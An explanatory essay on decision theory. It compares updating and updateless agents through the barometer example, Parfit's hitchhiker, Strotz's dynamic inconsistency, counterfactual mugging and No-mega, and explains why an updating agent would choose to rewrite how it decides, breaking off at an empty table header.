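# Why agents that update on evidence can want to rewrite themselves, and how choosing policies from a fixed prior avoids it

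## Before 2009: when updating and planning agree, and when commitment pays

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. On the standard account, which philosophers and economists call Bayesian, the agent holds probabilities, revises them as evidence arrives, and always picks the act with the highest expected utility according to its current probabilities. Usually, an agent that plans in advance how to respond to each thing it might learn will make the same choices as an agent that waits, learns and then decides.

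Sometimes, though, an agent can foresee that after learning something true it will decline an act that it now wants its later self to perform, even though its values will stay the same and its beliefs will only improve. Such an agent would have a reason to change how it chooses, if it could. The standard example is counterfactual mugging, a problem from 2009 in which an agent gets a reward on one result of a coin toss only if it would pay on the other. Updateless decision theory removes the conflict by having the agent choose a whole policy, using probabilities that observation never changes. Philosophers and AI researchers still disagree about whether the conflict shows a fault in updating.

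Most of the ideas in that disagreement predate 2009. They come from work on why anyone should learn from evidence in the standard way, and from a separate literature on people who make plans and then fail to follow them.

### The basic terms, in one example

Suppose a walker must decide whether to carry an umbrella, and can look at a barometer before she leaves. Her *prior* is the set of probabilities she holds before looking. She gives 0.3 to rain with a low reading, 0.1 to rain with a high reading, 0.1 to dry weather with a low reading and 0.5 to dry weather with a high reading. Her utilities, the numbers that measure how much she values each outcome, are 10 for a dry walk without an umbrella, 0 for getting soaked, and 6 for any walk with an umbrella. The *expected utility* of an act is the average of the utilities it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities. Before she looks, both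 acts have an expected utility of 6, because carrying the umbrella guarantees 6 and leaving it behind gives a 0.6 chance of 10 and a 0.4 chance of 0.

When she reads the barometer, she *updates*, or conditions, by dropping the possibilities that the reading excludes and rescaling the probabilities of the rest to add up to one. After a low reading, the probability of rain is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75, and leaving the umbrella is worth only 2.5, so she takes it. After a high reading, the probability of rain is 1/6 and leaving the umbrella is worth about 8.3, so she leaves it.

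A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. A *branch* is one way an uncertain event could turn out, with everything that follows from it. The walker faces two branches, one for each reading, and has four possible policies. Their values under her prior are as follows.

| Policy | From the low-reading branch | From the high-reading branch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
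| Always carry | 2.4 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Never carry | 1.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Carry only after a low reading | 2.4 | 5.0 | 7.4 |
| Carry only after a high reading | 1.0 | 3.6 | 4.6 |

An agent is *updateful* if it chooses each action by its expected utility after updating, and *updateless* if it chooses what has the highest expected utility under the prior, regardless of what it has since observed. The walker's behavior doesn't show which kind she is, because her best policy is the one she would follow anyway by updating first and then choosing.

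Expected utility theory doesn't settle which probabilities to use when an act is evidence about something it doesn't cause. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, leaves the probability term in the formula unspecified and gets different theories by filling it in differently. An evidential decision theorist weighs each outcome by its probability given that she performs the act. A causal decision theorist weighs it by how probable it would be if she performed the act, counting only the act's effects and ignoring what it merely indicates. They disagree in Newcomb's problem, where a nearly perfect predictor has put a million dollars in the first of two boxes if the agent was predicted to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The second box always holds a thousand dollars. The evidential decision theorist takes only the first box, because people who do so usually find the million.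 The causal decision theorist takes both, because the contents are already fixed and taking both gets her a thousand dollars more than taking only the first.

### Why updating is normally the best plan

The agreement between the walker's plan and her later choice has a short proof. Write π for a policy, π(o) for the action it assigns to the observation o, and P for the prior. With no special assumptions, the value of a policy is

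V(π) = Σ P(o | π) × EU(o, π)

where the sum runs over all the observations the agent might make. The first factor is the chance of making the observation for an agent with that policy, and the second is the expected utility of being in that position with that policy. Two conditions make the formula much simpler.

The first condition is *independence*, meaning that the probability of an observation does not depend on the policy, so P(o | π) = P(o). For example, the barometer reads low with probability 0.4 whatever policy the walker follows.

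The second condition is *separability*, which means that the payoff after an observation depends only on the response to that observation. How wet she gets after a low reading does not depend on what she would have done after a high one.

If both hold, the value of the policy becomes

V(π) = Σ P(o) × EU(π(o) | o)

and each observation contributes a term containing a choice of its own. To make the whole sum as large as possible, the agent can make each term as large as possible and ignore the others. The factor P(o) is a constant that no response can change, so it has no effect on which response is best. That leaves the expected utility of the response given o, which is the quantity an updating agent maximises. (An observation with prior probability zero adds nothing to the sum, so there the prior leaves the response open.)

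The step from the whole sum to its separate terms fails if either condition is missing. Without independence, a response that lowers utility after one observation can still raise the sum by making a better observation more likely. Without separability, a response that loses in its own branch can gain more in another, as in counterfactual mugging.

Brown (1976), in *Conditionalization and Expected Utility*, used this kind of reasoning to defend updating itself. His agent knows that she will soon learn exactly one of a set of mutually exclusive propositions. She must choose now how to revise her credences (her degrees of belief), knowing that she will then choose the act that looks best by her revised credences. Brown proved that, by her present credences, she never expects to do worse by conditioning than by following another rule, and that for some sets of options she expects to do better.

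Pettigrew (2012), in *Bayesian epistemology III*, gives the proof in full. Take any piece of evidence E, and let a* be the act with the highest expected utility after conditioning on E. By definition, for every other act a,

Σ c(w | E) × U(a*, w) ≥ Σ c(w | E) × U(a, w)

where w ranges over the possible worlds in which E is true, c is the agent's present credence and U is utility. Inside E, the conditional credence c(w | E) equals c(w)/c(E). Multiplying both sides by c(E) therefore turns a comparison by later credences into a comparison by present ones. Adding up the results for every E she might learn gives the theorem.

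This proof assumes both independence and separability without naming them. Independence holds because the credences c(w) stay the same whichever rule the agent adopts. Separability holds because the utility function depends only on an act and the world in which she performs it, not on what she would have done on different evidence. Counting facts about her dispositions as part of the world would let utility depend on them, but the probability of a world would then depend on the rule she picks, so independence would fail.

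Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, reached a similar conclusion without mentioning acts. They gave the agent an epistemic utility function, which scores her credences by how well they fit the actual state of the world, and proved that under certain conditions conditioning is the only updating rule that maximises expected epistemic utility. The proof follows Brown's almost line by line, but it needs an extra premise that each set of credences has a higher expected score than any rival when those same credences are used to calculate the expectation. The Brier score, which penalises the squared distance between credences and the truth, satisfies this premise. *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) presents James Joyce's argument for the premise. Any set of credences would be the only rational one for an agent who learned that it matched the objective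 chances. If an accuracy measure gave another set a higher expected score by those credences, it would permit her to make an irrational change. Alan Hájek has objected to this argument.

A betting argument also supports conditionalization. David Lewis proved that in certain learning situations, an agent who follows any other rule will accept a series of bets, spread over time, that together guarantee a loss. Rescorla, in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, describes how Bas van Fraassen extended the argument to Reflection, the principle that an agent should defer now to the credences she expects to have later. Many philosophers took the extension as a warning sign about such arguments, since people sometimes know that their later credences will come from misleading evidence. Rescorla argues that the extension fails because the bookmaker would need infallible knowledge of the agent's credences,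 but he leaves open whether Lewis's original argument succeeds. The doubt about Reflection differs from the problem in the cases below, where the agent accepts her later beliefs and objects only to what she will do with them.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a case in which independence fails. A traveller's car breaks down in the desert at midnight, and only one other driver comes by. She has no money with her, so she offers to pay him a large reward after he drives her home. When she lies, a blush or her tone of voice always gives her away. She is also never self-denying, meaning that she never does what she believes will be worse for her. She knows that she will have nothing to gain by paying once she is home. The driver can see this, so he leaves her there.

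In the version now common in decision theory, the payment is due when they reach the city. Let survival be worth 1,000,000 and the reward cost 1,000, and suppose at first that the driver can tell perfectly whether she will pay. If her policy is to pay, she reaches the city and ends with 999,000, whereas if her policy is to refuse, she stays in the desert and ends with nothing. The policy of paying is therefore far better by her prior.

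Once she is in the city and has updated on that observation, she gives being there a probability of one. Paying would leave her with 999,000, and keeping the money would leave her with 1,000,000. A causal decision theorist refuses to pay because nothing she does now can put her back in the desert. An evidential decision theorist also refuses, because she already knows that she was rescued and paying would be no further evidence of it.

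She maximises the formula's second factor, the expected utility of being in the city, and ignores the first, the probability of getting there. Ignoring that probability does no harm when it is constant, but here it is one or zero depending on what she would do in the city. Separability still holds, because if the driver leaves her, she gets nothing, whatever she would have done elsewhere. So the hitchhiker case shows the effect of losing only independence.

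Paying can be the better policy even if the driver sometimes misjudges her. If he judges her correctly with probability p, the policy of paying is worth p × 999,000 and the policy of refusing is worth (1 − p) × 1,000,000. Paying is better once p exceeds roughly 0.50025, so the driver only has to do slightly better than a coin toss.

Meacham discusses two more cases with this structure from the debate over Newcomb's problem. Allan Gibbard and William Harper made the boxes transparent, so the agent sees their contents before she chooses. Even the evidential decision theorist then takes both boxes, whatever she sees. The predictor expects this, so she usually leaves with a thousand dollars, while someone disposed to take only the first box whatever she saw would usually leave with a million.

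The other case, from Frank Arntzenius, involves ten baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox, with the Yankees 90% likely to win each. A bet on the Yankees wins one dollar or loses two, and a bet on the Red Sox wins two or loses one. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it. The evidential decision theorist then prefers the Red Sox whatever she hears, because she would either win two dollars instead of one or lose one instead of two. Always betting on the Red Sox loses about seven dollars on average over the ten games, while always betting on the Yankees wins about seven. The announcement depends on the policy, since someone who always bets on the Yankees is told she will win nine times in ten, and someone who always bets on the Red Sox only once. The causal decision theorist treats the announcement as irrelevant to the game, so she bets on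 the Yankees and does well.

These cases also show that whether independence fails can depend on whether one interprets the probability of an observation given a policy causally or evidentially. In the desert, the driver reads the traveller's face, so if the traveller could become someone who pays, the change would cause her rescue, and both causal and evidential decision theorists would want to make it. If a predictor filled the transparent boxes before the agent was born, only an evidential decision theorist would consider her policy relevant to what she will see.

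Parfit did not conclude that the hitchhiker's principles were mistaken. Adams (1989) sets out Parfit's position on S, the theory that each person has most reason to do what is best for herself. Parfit called S "indirectly individually self-defeating", because people are often worse off if they are disposed never to be self-denying. But he denied that this makes S fail in its own terms. On his view, a theory can be right about which act is rational even if the agent would be better off as someone who did not always do it.

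### Plans that the later self disobeys

An agent is *dynamically consistent* if the plan it makes now is the one it will still prefer when the time comes to act. The plan is a policy, which specifies an action for each possible observation, so acting differently after new evidence need not be a change of mind. The walker who had no preference about the umbrella at breakfast and takes it after a low reading is consistent, since her plan already included taking it in that case. The hitchhiker is inconsistent because she prefers the policy of paying on arrival while she is in the desert, but prefers to keep the money once she arrives.

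Economists had been studying a similar conflict since the 1950s. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a person dividing a fixed stock of consumption over a period of time. The person gives less weight to satisfactions the further they are from the present, so the weights change as time passes. Strotz showed that the best plan at one date is generally not the best plan at a later one, even if everything turns out as expected.

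Suppose the person's satisfaction grows with the logarithm of each year's consumption, so that the best division is proportional to the weights she gives the years. She gives a weight of 1 to the current year, 0.5 to the next and 0.4 to the year after. In 1956, with 190 units to divide, she plans to consume 100 that year, 50 in 1957 and 40 in 1958. When 1957 comes, she has 90 units left, but 1957 now has a weight of 1 and 1958 a weight of 0.5, so she divides the remainder into 60 and 30.

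Only discounting at a constant rate, which Strotz called "the harmony case", prevents this. Each further year of delay then reduces the weight by the same proportion. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 and a stock of 175 units, the plan in 1956 is 100, 50 and 25. In 1957 the remaining 75 units again divide into 50 and 25. Strotz thought the assumption that people discount this way needed a rationale, and he offered one. But he found nothing patently irrational in a person who would later disagree with her own plans, provided she took that into account.

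His paper deliberately leaves out risk and uncertainty. The person learns nothing unexpected between 1956 and 1957, so the inconsistency comes entirely from her preferences, which change with the date. The hitchhiker, by contrast, values survival and money in the city exactly as she did in the desert, and only her knowledge has changed. Shefrin (2025), writing on changing utility functions, makes a related distinction between people who keep putting a task off and people who plan which risks to take and then change their minds as events unfold, and counts both as dynamically inconsistent.

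One way to tell the two sources of disagreement apart is to imagine giving the later self the earlier self's preferences. This removes the disagreement in Strotz's case but not in the hitchhiker's, since her preferences never changed. The usual remarks about weakness of will do not help much with her, because she is not tempted by anything she did not want before.

Strotz described two strategies for a person who foresees the conflict. She can precommit by removing the later options or attaching a penalty to them, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. Or she can accept that she would not follow some plans and choose the best of those she would. The hitchhiker would not follow a plan to pay on arrival, so under the second strategy she rejects it and dies in the desert. Precommitting would save her if she had a way to do it there.

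The philosopher Edward McClennen defended a third answer in 1990, which he called resolute choice. A resolute agent settles on the plan that is best at the outset and later acts on it because it was the plan, even where she would have chosen differently without it. A resolute hitchhiker decides in the desert to pay, the driver sees that she means it, and she pays in the city. She doesn't need ropes or penalties, but she does need to have made the plan beforehand, so she has no resolution to keep when she meets a problem she never thought about. Meacham notes that under McClennen's proposal, and similar ones from Michael Bratman and David Gauthier, what agents should do depends on what they have previously planned or committed themselves to, and not only on their present beliefs, values and options.

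### Is the inability to bind oneself a fault?

A defender of the standard theory can reply that the hitchhiker chooses correctly throughout and merely lacks a useful ability. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne gave this reply its clearest form in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2003, published in *Mind* in 2004). In their main example, which involves no prediction, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that the offers end within a fixed time. She may eat whatever she takes, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from the Garden. At each offer she can reason that one more piece makes no difference to whether the total is infinite, so she gains by taking it, and she ends up taking them all. In Meacham's version the pieces are worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and expulsion subtracts 10, so she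 ends up nine units worse off than if she had refused every piece.

Each choice looks right to Eve, but together her choices are disastrous. She learns nothing troublesome along the way, so the case doesn't count against updating. Arntzenius and colleagues first point out a gap in Satan's argument. If Eve thought that taking the first piece would lead her to take the rest, and that refusing it would lead her to refuse the rest, she should refuse. But if she is sure that her present choice has no influence on later ones, they accept that she is rationally required to take every piece. Announcing a plan to stop after a million doesn't help, because when the next piece comes she can abandon the plan and has a good reason to.

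To make this easier to accept, they replace Eve with an infinite row of advisers in separate cubicles, who each decide about one piece and care only about Eve's interests. Adviser 37 cannot affect the others and should recommend taking piece 37, and none of the advisers makes a mistake by reasoning this way. An evidential decision theorist might say that by refusing, adviser 37 would gain evidence that similar advisers refuse too, but the three authors are causal decision theorists and reject that reasoning.

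They argue that such agents suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". This rests on a more general claim that people make particular decisions at particular times, and if each decision is rational, a theory of rationality has nothing left to criticise. They think a norm that applied only to the whole sequence could not motivate anyone. They do agree that binding is valuable, even to agents whose values, unlike those of Ulysses, never change. But anyone who evaluates policies has to reject their general claim or find a way around it.

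Under the Binding Principle, which Meacham draws from their reply, a counterintuitive result does not count against a theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Binding, he notes, could mean having extra acts available, each leading straight to the outcome of a whole course of action, or it could mean having the willpower to carry out whatever one has planned. Only the extra acts help an agent who remains a standard decision theorist. Willpower changes nothing if she plans to do what the standard theory recommends, and if she plans something else and carries it out, she has stopped following that theory. A resolute agent is therefore better described as following a different theory.

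Meacham then rejects the principle by comparing it with an older response to a problem called Death in Damascus. A man must go to Damascus or Aleppo, and Death, an excellent predictor, is waiting in whichever city he expects the man to choose. A causal decision theorist who leans towards one city immediately finds the other more attractive. Some philosophers answered that this instability disappears if the man can decide by a random device that Death cannot predict. Meacham objects that this describes a different and much easier problem. The same objection applies to binding, because saying that Eve would be fine if she could bind herself means only that she would be fine in a different situation.

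He does allow the Binding Principle a more modest relative. If no theory at all could avoid a bad result without binding, it would be unfair to hold the result against one theory in particular. But some theories can avoid it, and he constructs one. Call a function from decision problems to acts a comprehensive strategy, which is in effect a policy for a whole life. Its cohesive expected utility is

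CoEU(s) = Σ ic(w : s) × iu(w)

where ic stands for the agent's initial credences, iu for her initial utilities, and the colon marks the slot that evidential and causal theorists fill differently. The agent performs whatever act the best strategy assigns to her present problem. In effect she does what she would have bound herself to do. With evidential probabilities in the slot, the hitchhiker pays, and unlike the resolute agent she needs no earlier plan and no special strength of will. Meacham's rule is a close relative of updateless decision theory, which others were developing at about the same time.

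People who heard the idea asked Meacham why anyone should do what seemed reasonable by her initial credences rather than her current ones. He replied that if "reasonable" means maximising current expected utility, the question assumes what is at issue. He added that current evidence still counts, since the strategy can assign different acts to agents who have learned different things. This answers the charge that cohesive agents ignore what they learn, but it is less help to somebody who simply finds it odd to pay in the city. Meacham grants that his rules have counterintuitive results. An agent following the evidential version takes only one of the two transparent boxes, even though she can see what both contain. Under his rules, an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of the local bar should go there, because the strategy "go and do not drink" scores best, even though she expects to drink.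 It is also not obvious which credences are the initial ones. Meacham finds an agent's first credences in life an arbitrary choice, and prefers those she ought to have with no evidence.

### Approving of one's own way of choosing

Brian Skyrms observed in 1982 that choosing a decision theory is itself a decision problem, and that a theory applied to this problem may recommend a rival. Meacham calls a decision rule self-recommending, from a given standpoint, when it ranks the strategies of an agent who follows it among the best.

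To exclude uninteresting failures, Meacham restricts the test to agents who expect to update by conditioning, keep their values, and follow their rule without lapses. For example, someone who knows that a coin landed heads, and that she will forget this before she can bet, would want her later self to bet on heads whatever she then believes. Someone who expects to stop caring about other people and care only about money would want to be bound by her present values. The standard theories fail even the restricted test, since evidential decision theory does not recommend itself to an agent about to face the transparent boxes, nor causal decision theory to Eve.

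*Self-modification* is an act by which an agent changes how it will make future choices. Later writers, considering agents that can rewrite their own programs, distinguish two properties. An agent is *reflectively consistent* if, when offered a change to its way of choosing, it can approve keeping the one it has. It is *reflectively stable* if it approves only successors that share its way of choosing, which is a stronger requirement. Suppose an agent accepts any option with an expected utility of at least 100 and expects to reach 100 by carrying on as it is. It can approve staying the same, so it is reflectively consistent. It would equally approve turning itself into an agent that always seeks the highest expected utility, if it expected at least 100 from that too, so it is not reflectively stable.

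The updating hitchhiker has neither property. In the desert, keeping her way of choosing is worth nothing to her and becoming someone who pays is worth 999,000, so she cannot approve of staying as she is. The walker with the barometer can approve of remaining an updater, because both conditions hold for her and she therefore expects no other policy to do better than the one she already follows. But an updateless successor would carry the umbrella on the same days, so if she expected to deal only with barometers, she would have no reason to reject that successor.

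## 2009: the counterfactual mugging problem

The hitchhiker who pays in the city at least got home by being someone who pays. In March 2009, Vladimir Nesov's short post *Counterfactual Mugging* described a harder case, in which the agent who pays gets nothing for it and knows that she never will. The post appeared on LessWrong, a new internet forum that became the main place for discussing updateless decision theory.

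### The problem and its stipulations

Omega, a being that can predict people's decisions, tells the agent that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks her for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would pay the $100 on tails. She must decide whether to pay.

If the coin lands tails, Omega asks for the money regardless of its prediction, so she learns nothing about the prediction from being asked. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After tails, she loses $100 if she pays and nothing if she refuses.

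Nesov said in the discussion under the post that he wanted a case where the correct decision, as he understood it, looks like losing. He added several stipulations to rule out easier reasons for paying. The agent knows that Omega is honest and that she will never meet it again. If she might meet it again, she could treat the $100 as an investment. One reader calculated that if paying now commits her to paying next time, and the chance of a next time is r, paying is worth 4,950r − 100 dollars. This is positive when r exceeds about 2%, which would give even a causal decision theorist a reason to pay.

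The agent also had no warning. With notice, she could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 if she refused to pay. If the coin then landed tails, refusing would cost her $1,000 and paying would cost $100, so she would pay, and Omega would predict that. The LessWrong wiki's entry, also titled *Counterfactual Mugging*, reports general agreement that an agent who can commit herself in advance should do so. The dispute is about what she should do if she had no chance to commit.

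On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, a quantum event turns out each way in some world, so another version of the agent might really be receiving $10,000. Nesov addressed this in a postscript by supposing that the coin is deterministic and lands tails in practically all of these worlds. One reader objected that such a coin isn't fair. Others answered that it is fair given what the agent knows, because before the toss she had no reason to expect one result more than the other, which is all the calculation needs. Omega could even have known the result in advance, as long as that knowledge didn't affect its decision to offer the deal.

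Some readers proposed another solution. Omega might make its prediction by simulating the agent, and she can't tell whether she is the simulation. If she is, her answer helps decide whether the real agent gets $10,000, so she has an ordinary reason to pay. But Omega might be able to predict her answer without a simulation, for example by checking which decision theory she follows. In the intended problem, the agent knows that she is real and that the coin really landed tails.

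Joshua Von Korff, then a physics graduate student at Berkeley, had thought of a similar case earlier. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran blogged about their discussions in May 2007. In Von Korff's example, a traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god each day. She can give the beggar a penny. The god gives her a gold coin if and only if she would have given a penny if she had met a beggar instead. Von Korff proposed planning all one's future decisions to maximise expected utility as judged now, and then sticking to the plan, so the traveller gives the penny. Easwaran thought it was odd to give the penny once she can see that she has met a beggar. Von Korff pointed out that if this were the only way to get food, everyone would see the generous doing well, and generosity would spread. His argument doesn't apply to Nesov's version,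 where a single agent meets Omega once and loses.

### When paying is the better policy

Let q be the prior probability of heads, R the reward and C the price. If Omega never errs, paying is the better policy when

qR > (1 − q)C

With a fair coin, paying is the better policy if the reward is larger than the price. With Nesov's amounts, it is better as long as the prior probability of heads was above 100/10,100, or about 1%. These calculations treat dollars as utilities, but the reward is a hundred times the price, so most people who value each extra dollar somewhat less than the last would still find the bet attractive.

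Omega doesn't have to be perfect either. Suppose it predicts correctly with probability a, whichever policy the agent has. Then paying is worth qaR − (1 − q)C and refusing is worth q(1 − a)R, because a refuser sometimes gets the reward by mistake. Paying is better when

q(2a − 1)R > (1 − q)C

For the fair coin and the original amounts, this means a must exceed 0.505. A predictor slightly better than chance is enough, as with the hitchhiker's driver.

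The stranger's honesty matters more in practice. Suppose a proportion h of the strangers who might tell this story are honest, and the rest are swindlers who always report tails. A policy of paying whenever asked is worth an average of 4,950h − 100(1 − h) dollars per stranger, which is positive only if h is above about 2%. Most people would estimate h to be far lower, which may be part of why paying feels so foolish.

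One reader defended paying by imagining that the coin had landed heads and Omega had said, "I would have given you $10,000, but I predicted that you would refuse to pay." Anyone would then wish they had been willing to pay. Another reader noticed that the same argument works with the amounts reversed. Someone who missed out on $100 because she would have refused to pay $10,000 would also regret it, even though a policy of paying loses $4,950 on average with a fair coin. Regret about one result doesn't show which policy is better, because the rule weighs both results by their probabilities. If the chance of tails were only one in a billion, even agreeing to pay $10,000 on tails to get $100 on heads would be a good policy.

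### Why causal and evidential decision theory refuse

Causal and evidential decision theorists both first update on what Omega told them, assigning probability one to tails and zero to heads.

A causal decision theorist then supposes that she pays, and changes only what paying would cause. The toss is over and her payment can't affect it, so the probability of tails stays at one. Paying is therefore worth −100, since she loses $100 and gains nothing. Refusing is worth 0, so she refuses.

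An evidential decision theorist conditions on paying instead. Her payment is very good evidence that Omega predicted it. But that prediction is worth money only if the coin landed heads, and conditioning cannot raise a probability from zero:

P(heads | pay) = P(heads and pay) / P(pay) = 0

She also gets −100 for paying and 0 for refusing. In Newcomb's problem, taking only the first box can be good news because she hasn't seen what is in it. After tails, paying could be good news only about money she already knows she won't get.

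An evidential theorist who had to choose a policy before hearing the result would instead choose to pay. A causal theorist would too, if Omega had not yet made its prediction and her choice could influence it.

### A payoff that depends on the other branch

Splitting each policy's dollar value between the two branches shows where the updating agent's reasoning departs from the plan.

| Policy | From the heads branch | From the tails branch | Total |
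|---|---|---|---|
| Pay after tails | 5,000 | −50 | 4,950 |
| Refuse after tails | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Independence holds, because the coin lands tails half the time whatever the agent's policy is. Separability, the second condition for updating to be the best plan, fails because the payoff on heads, where she has no choice to make, depends on what she would do on tails. An updating agent considers only the tails branch, where refusing is better by $100, and ignores the $10,000 that refusing costs her on heads. In the hitchhiker problem, the agent neglected an effect on her chance of reaching the city, while here she neglects an effect on a payoff in a branch she knows she isn't in.

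Soares and Fallenstein, in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), argue that agents that select policies outperform agents that condition on their observations when the two methods recommend different actions. A policy selector can always act as a conditioning agent would, but not the reverse. Their claim holds for averages over both branches, weighted by the prior. Among agents who have seen tails, though, those who refuse to pay are $100 better off, and a defender of updating can say that only the choice of agents who have seen tails is in question.

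That reply is harder to give in cases where the paying agent herself benefits. *Two Types of Updatelessness* separates "all-upside" cases from "mixed-upside" ones, and the wiki entry places Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker in the first group. In an all-upside case, the agent who follows the better policy is better off in the situation where she acts on it. The hitchhiker who pays in the city is there because she is someone who pays, and refusers never reach the city. In a mixed-upside case such as counterfactual mugging, some of the benefit goes to a version of the agent in another branch. So a person could consistently pay the driver because payers get home, and still refuse to pay Omega.

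The wiki entry also describes a variant, proposed independently by Chris Leong and a LessWrong user called Cousin_it. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on the other result. Someone who always pays gains $9,900 on either result, and someone who never pays gets nothing. The entry presents this as support for considering the other branch in general. But paying in the variant benefits the agent in the branch she is actually in, and paying in the original problem does not, so a person can agree to pay in the variant and still refuse in the original. Some updating agents can also win in the variant. An evidential decision theorist may treat her payment on heads as evidence that she would also have paid on tails, and pay for that reason.

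Separability can also fail without anyone offering strange bargains. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a game in which Alice draws a card that is either high or low and may show it. In Scott Garrabrant's original version, a second player who can predict Alice's policy then states the probability that her card is high, and Alice loses the square of that probability in dollars. If she never shows the card, the second player always says one half, and she loses 25 cents each time. When the card is low, she can show it and lose nothing. But if that is her policy, the second player will know that any hidden card is high. She will then lose a dollar on every high card, and her average loss will rise from 25 cents to 50. Hiding a low card is like paying Omega, because she accepts a loss in one branch to keep a secret in the other. Garrabrant prefers this game to counterfactual mugging, which can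 feel like a trick, because here Alice creates the situation herself in order to withhold information.

### A second predictor that rewards refusers

A common objection is that there might just as easily be a predictor that rewards people for refusing. In the discussion under Nesov's post, a participant credited this idea to another user, Caspian, and the predictor came to be called No-mega. The agent has no decision to make when she meets No-mega. It predicts whether she would have paid if she had met Omega, been asked for $100 and never encountered No-mega. It gives her $10,000 if she would have refused and nothing if she would have paid.

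Suppose the agent has a box with a number p written on it. When she opens it, No-mega comes out with probability p, and otherwise Omega comes out and tosses its coin. One participant calculated which policy she should choose before opening it, using a reward of 10 and a price of 1 in place of 10,000 and 100. Paying Omega is then worth 4.5 × (1 − p), because its coin gives her 10 half the time and costs her 1 the other half. Refusing is worth 10p. Paying is better when

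4.5 × (1 − p) > 10p

which means that p must be below 9/29, or about 0.31. With Nesov's amounts, the limit is 99/299, or about 0.33.

So an updateless agent does not always pay Omega. If p is 0.5, then at the original stakes paying is worth $2,475 and refusing is worth $5,000, so she should refuse even when Omega appears. The participant who did this calculation concluded that the usual explanations of why an updateless agent pays are incomplete. That seems fair, since people who give those explanations usually take for granted that p is close to zero.

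The example doesn't support updating, however. An updating agent refuses Omega whatever value of p is on the box. If p is 0.1, her policy is worth $1,000, while paying is worth $4,455. When p is above the limit, she has the better policy, but she didn't use p to choose it. An agent who refuses Omega because No-mega might have come out instead is counting money that her refusal would earn in another branch, which an updating agent doesn't do.

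Participants also disagreed about which value of p applies once Omega has appeared. One said that Omega's presence is a given in the problem, so the chance of No-mega is by then negligible. Another replied that an updateless agent isn't supposed to update on having met Omega. The answer depends on what goes into the prior. If it includes Nesov's description of the situation, which has no second predictor, then p is zero and she should pay. If it is the prior of someone who has never heard of such beings, she needs to estimate how likely each one is.

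Another reply is that the rivals cancel out. For every No-mega there could be an opposite being that gives $10,000 to people who would pay Omega, and without evidence the two seem about equally likely. The cancellation only has to be approximate, since paying remains the better policy as long as No-mega's probability exceeds its opposite's by less than about half the probability of meeting Omega. But this margin shrinks as the rivals' prizes grow. If each prize were a million dollars, the margin would be about half a percent of the probability of meeting Omega, and it is hard to see how anyone could estimate such small probabilities that precisely. One participant, who had imagined a being that scans people's brains and empties the bank accounts of those committed to paying, asked how to make such estimates without favouring the games that people happen to have thought of.

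## 2009 to 2015: why an updating agent would rewrite itself

Nesov's agent first hears of the deal after the coin has landed tails. Suppose instead that she hears of it the day before and can change how she will choose the next day. If she is an updating agent, her own way of choosing will lead her to want to become someone who pays.

### The argument in steps

1. The agent foresees that Omega may toss its coin tomorrow and, on tails, ask her for $100.
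2. She chooses by updating, so she predicts that after tails she will refuse.
3. By her present probabilities, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth nothing.
4. She can change today how she will choose tomorrow, and Omega will then predict what the changed agent would do.
5. She therefore expects to gain $4,950 by becoming an agent who pays, and she prefers the change if it costs less than that.

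She works out the expected utility of each act open to her, using everything she knows today, and picks the best one, which is to change herself. A defender of updating therefore can't object that the argument assumes an updateless standard.

The second step matters because an agent who misjudges her later self sees no need to change. Benja Fallenstein, who later worked on decision theory with Nate Soares, described a version in which Omega charges $1 to take part, paid before the coin toss. An updating agent who wrongly expects to pay on tails will pay the $1. She would then refuse to pay on tails and get nothing on heads, because Omega predicted the refusal, so she loses her dollar either way. If she foresees that she will refuse, she keeps the dollar but still misses a bet worth $4,949 on average.

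### What the change is worth

Suppose someone charges a fee f for making the change. She pays it whichever way the coin lands, so the change is worth

0.5 × ($10,000 − f) + 0.5 × (−$100 − f) = $4,950 − f

and she should accept any fee below $4,950. If she thinks there is only a 1% chance that Omega will toss its coin for her at all, her limit falls to $49.50.

Her limit also depends on which other predictors she expects to meet. One such predictor, No-mega, rewards agents who refuse. If she thinks the chance of meeting No-mega is more than about half the chance of meeting Omega, she would rather stay as she is. An updating agent wants to change only if she expects the problems she faces to reward the change on balance.

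*Counterfactual Mugging* describes a contract under which she forfeits $1,000 if she refuses to pay Omega. Signing it would secure the same $4,950. Any certain penalty above $100 would be enough, and a $1,000 penalty works as long as she thinks the other party has more than a 10% chance of collecting it.

But the contract changes her payoffs without changing how she chooses, so after tails she still wishes she were free to refuse. If the other party offered to cancel the contract for $50, she would accept and keep her $100. A good predictor would foresee this and give her nothing on heads, so the contract must be one that nobody will cancel. An agent who had changed how she chooses would decline the offer, since she would pay Omega anyway. Such a change can also cover problems she has never thought of, while a contract covers only the problem it names.

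### When the preference disappears

Once she has seen tails, she gives heads a probability of zero, so becoming an agent who pays would only lose her $100. She would decline the change even if it were free, and would pay up to $100 to stop someone from imposing it on her. She might still want to change because of future tosses, but she would make an exception for the toss that has already landed tails.

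Causal and evidential decision theorists lose the preference at different moments. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry on the LessWrong wiki, works this out by supposing that Omega copies the agent at some point and uses the copy to predict her. With Nesov's amounts, each theorist assigns the following value to becoming an agent who pays, compared with staying as she is.

| When she can make the change | Causal decision theorist | Evidential decision theorist |
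|---|---|---|
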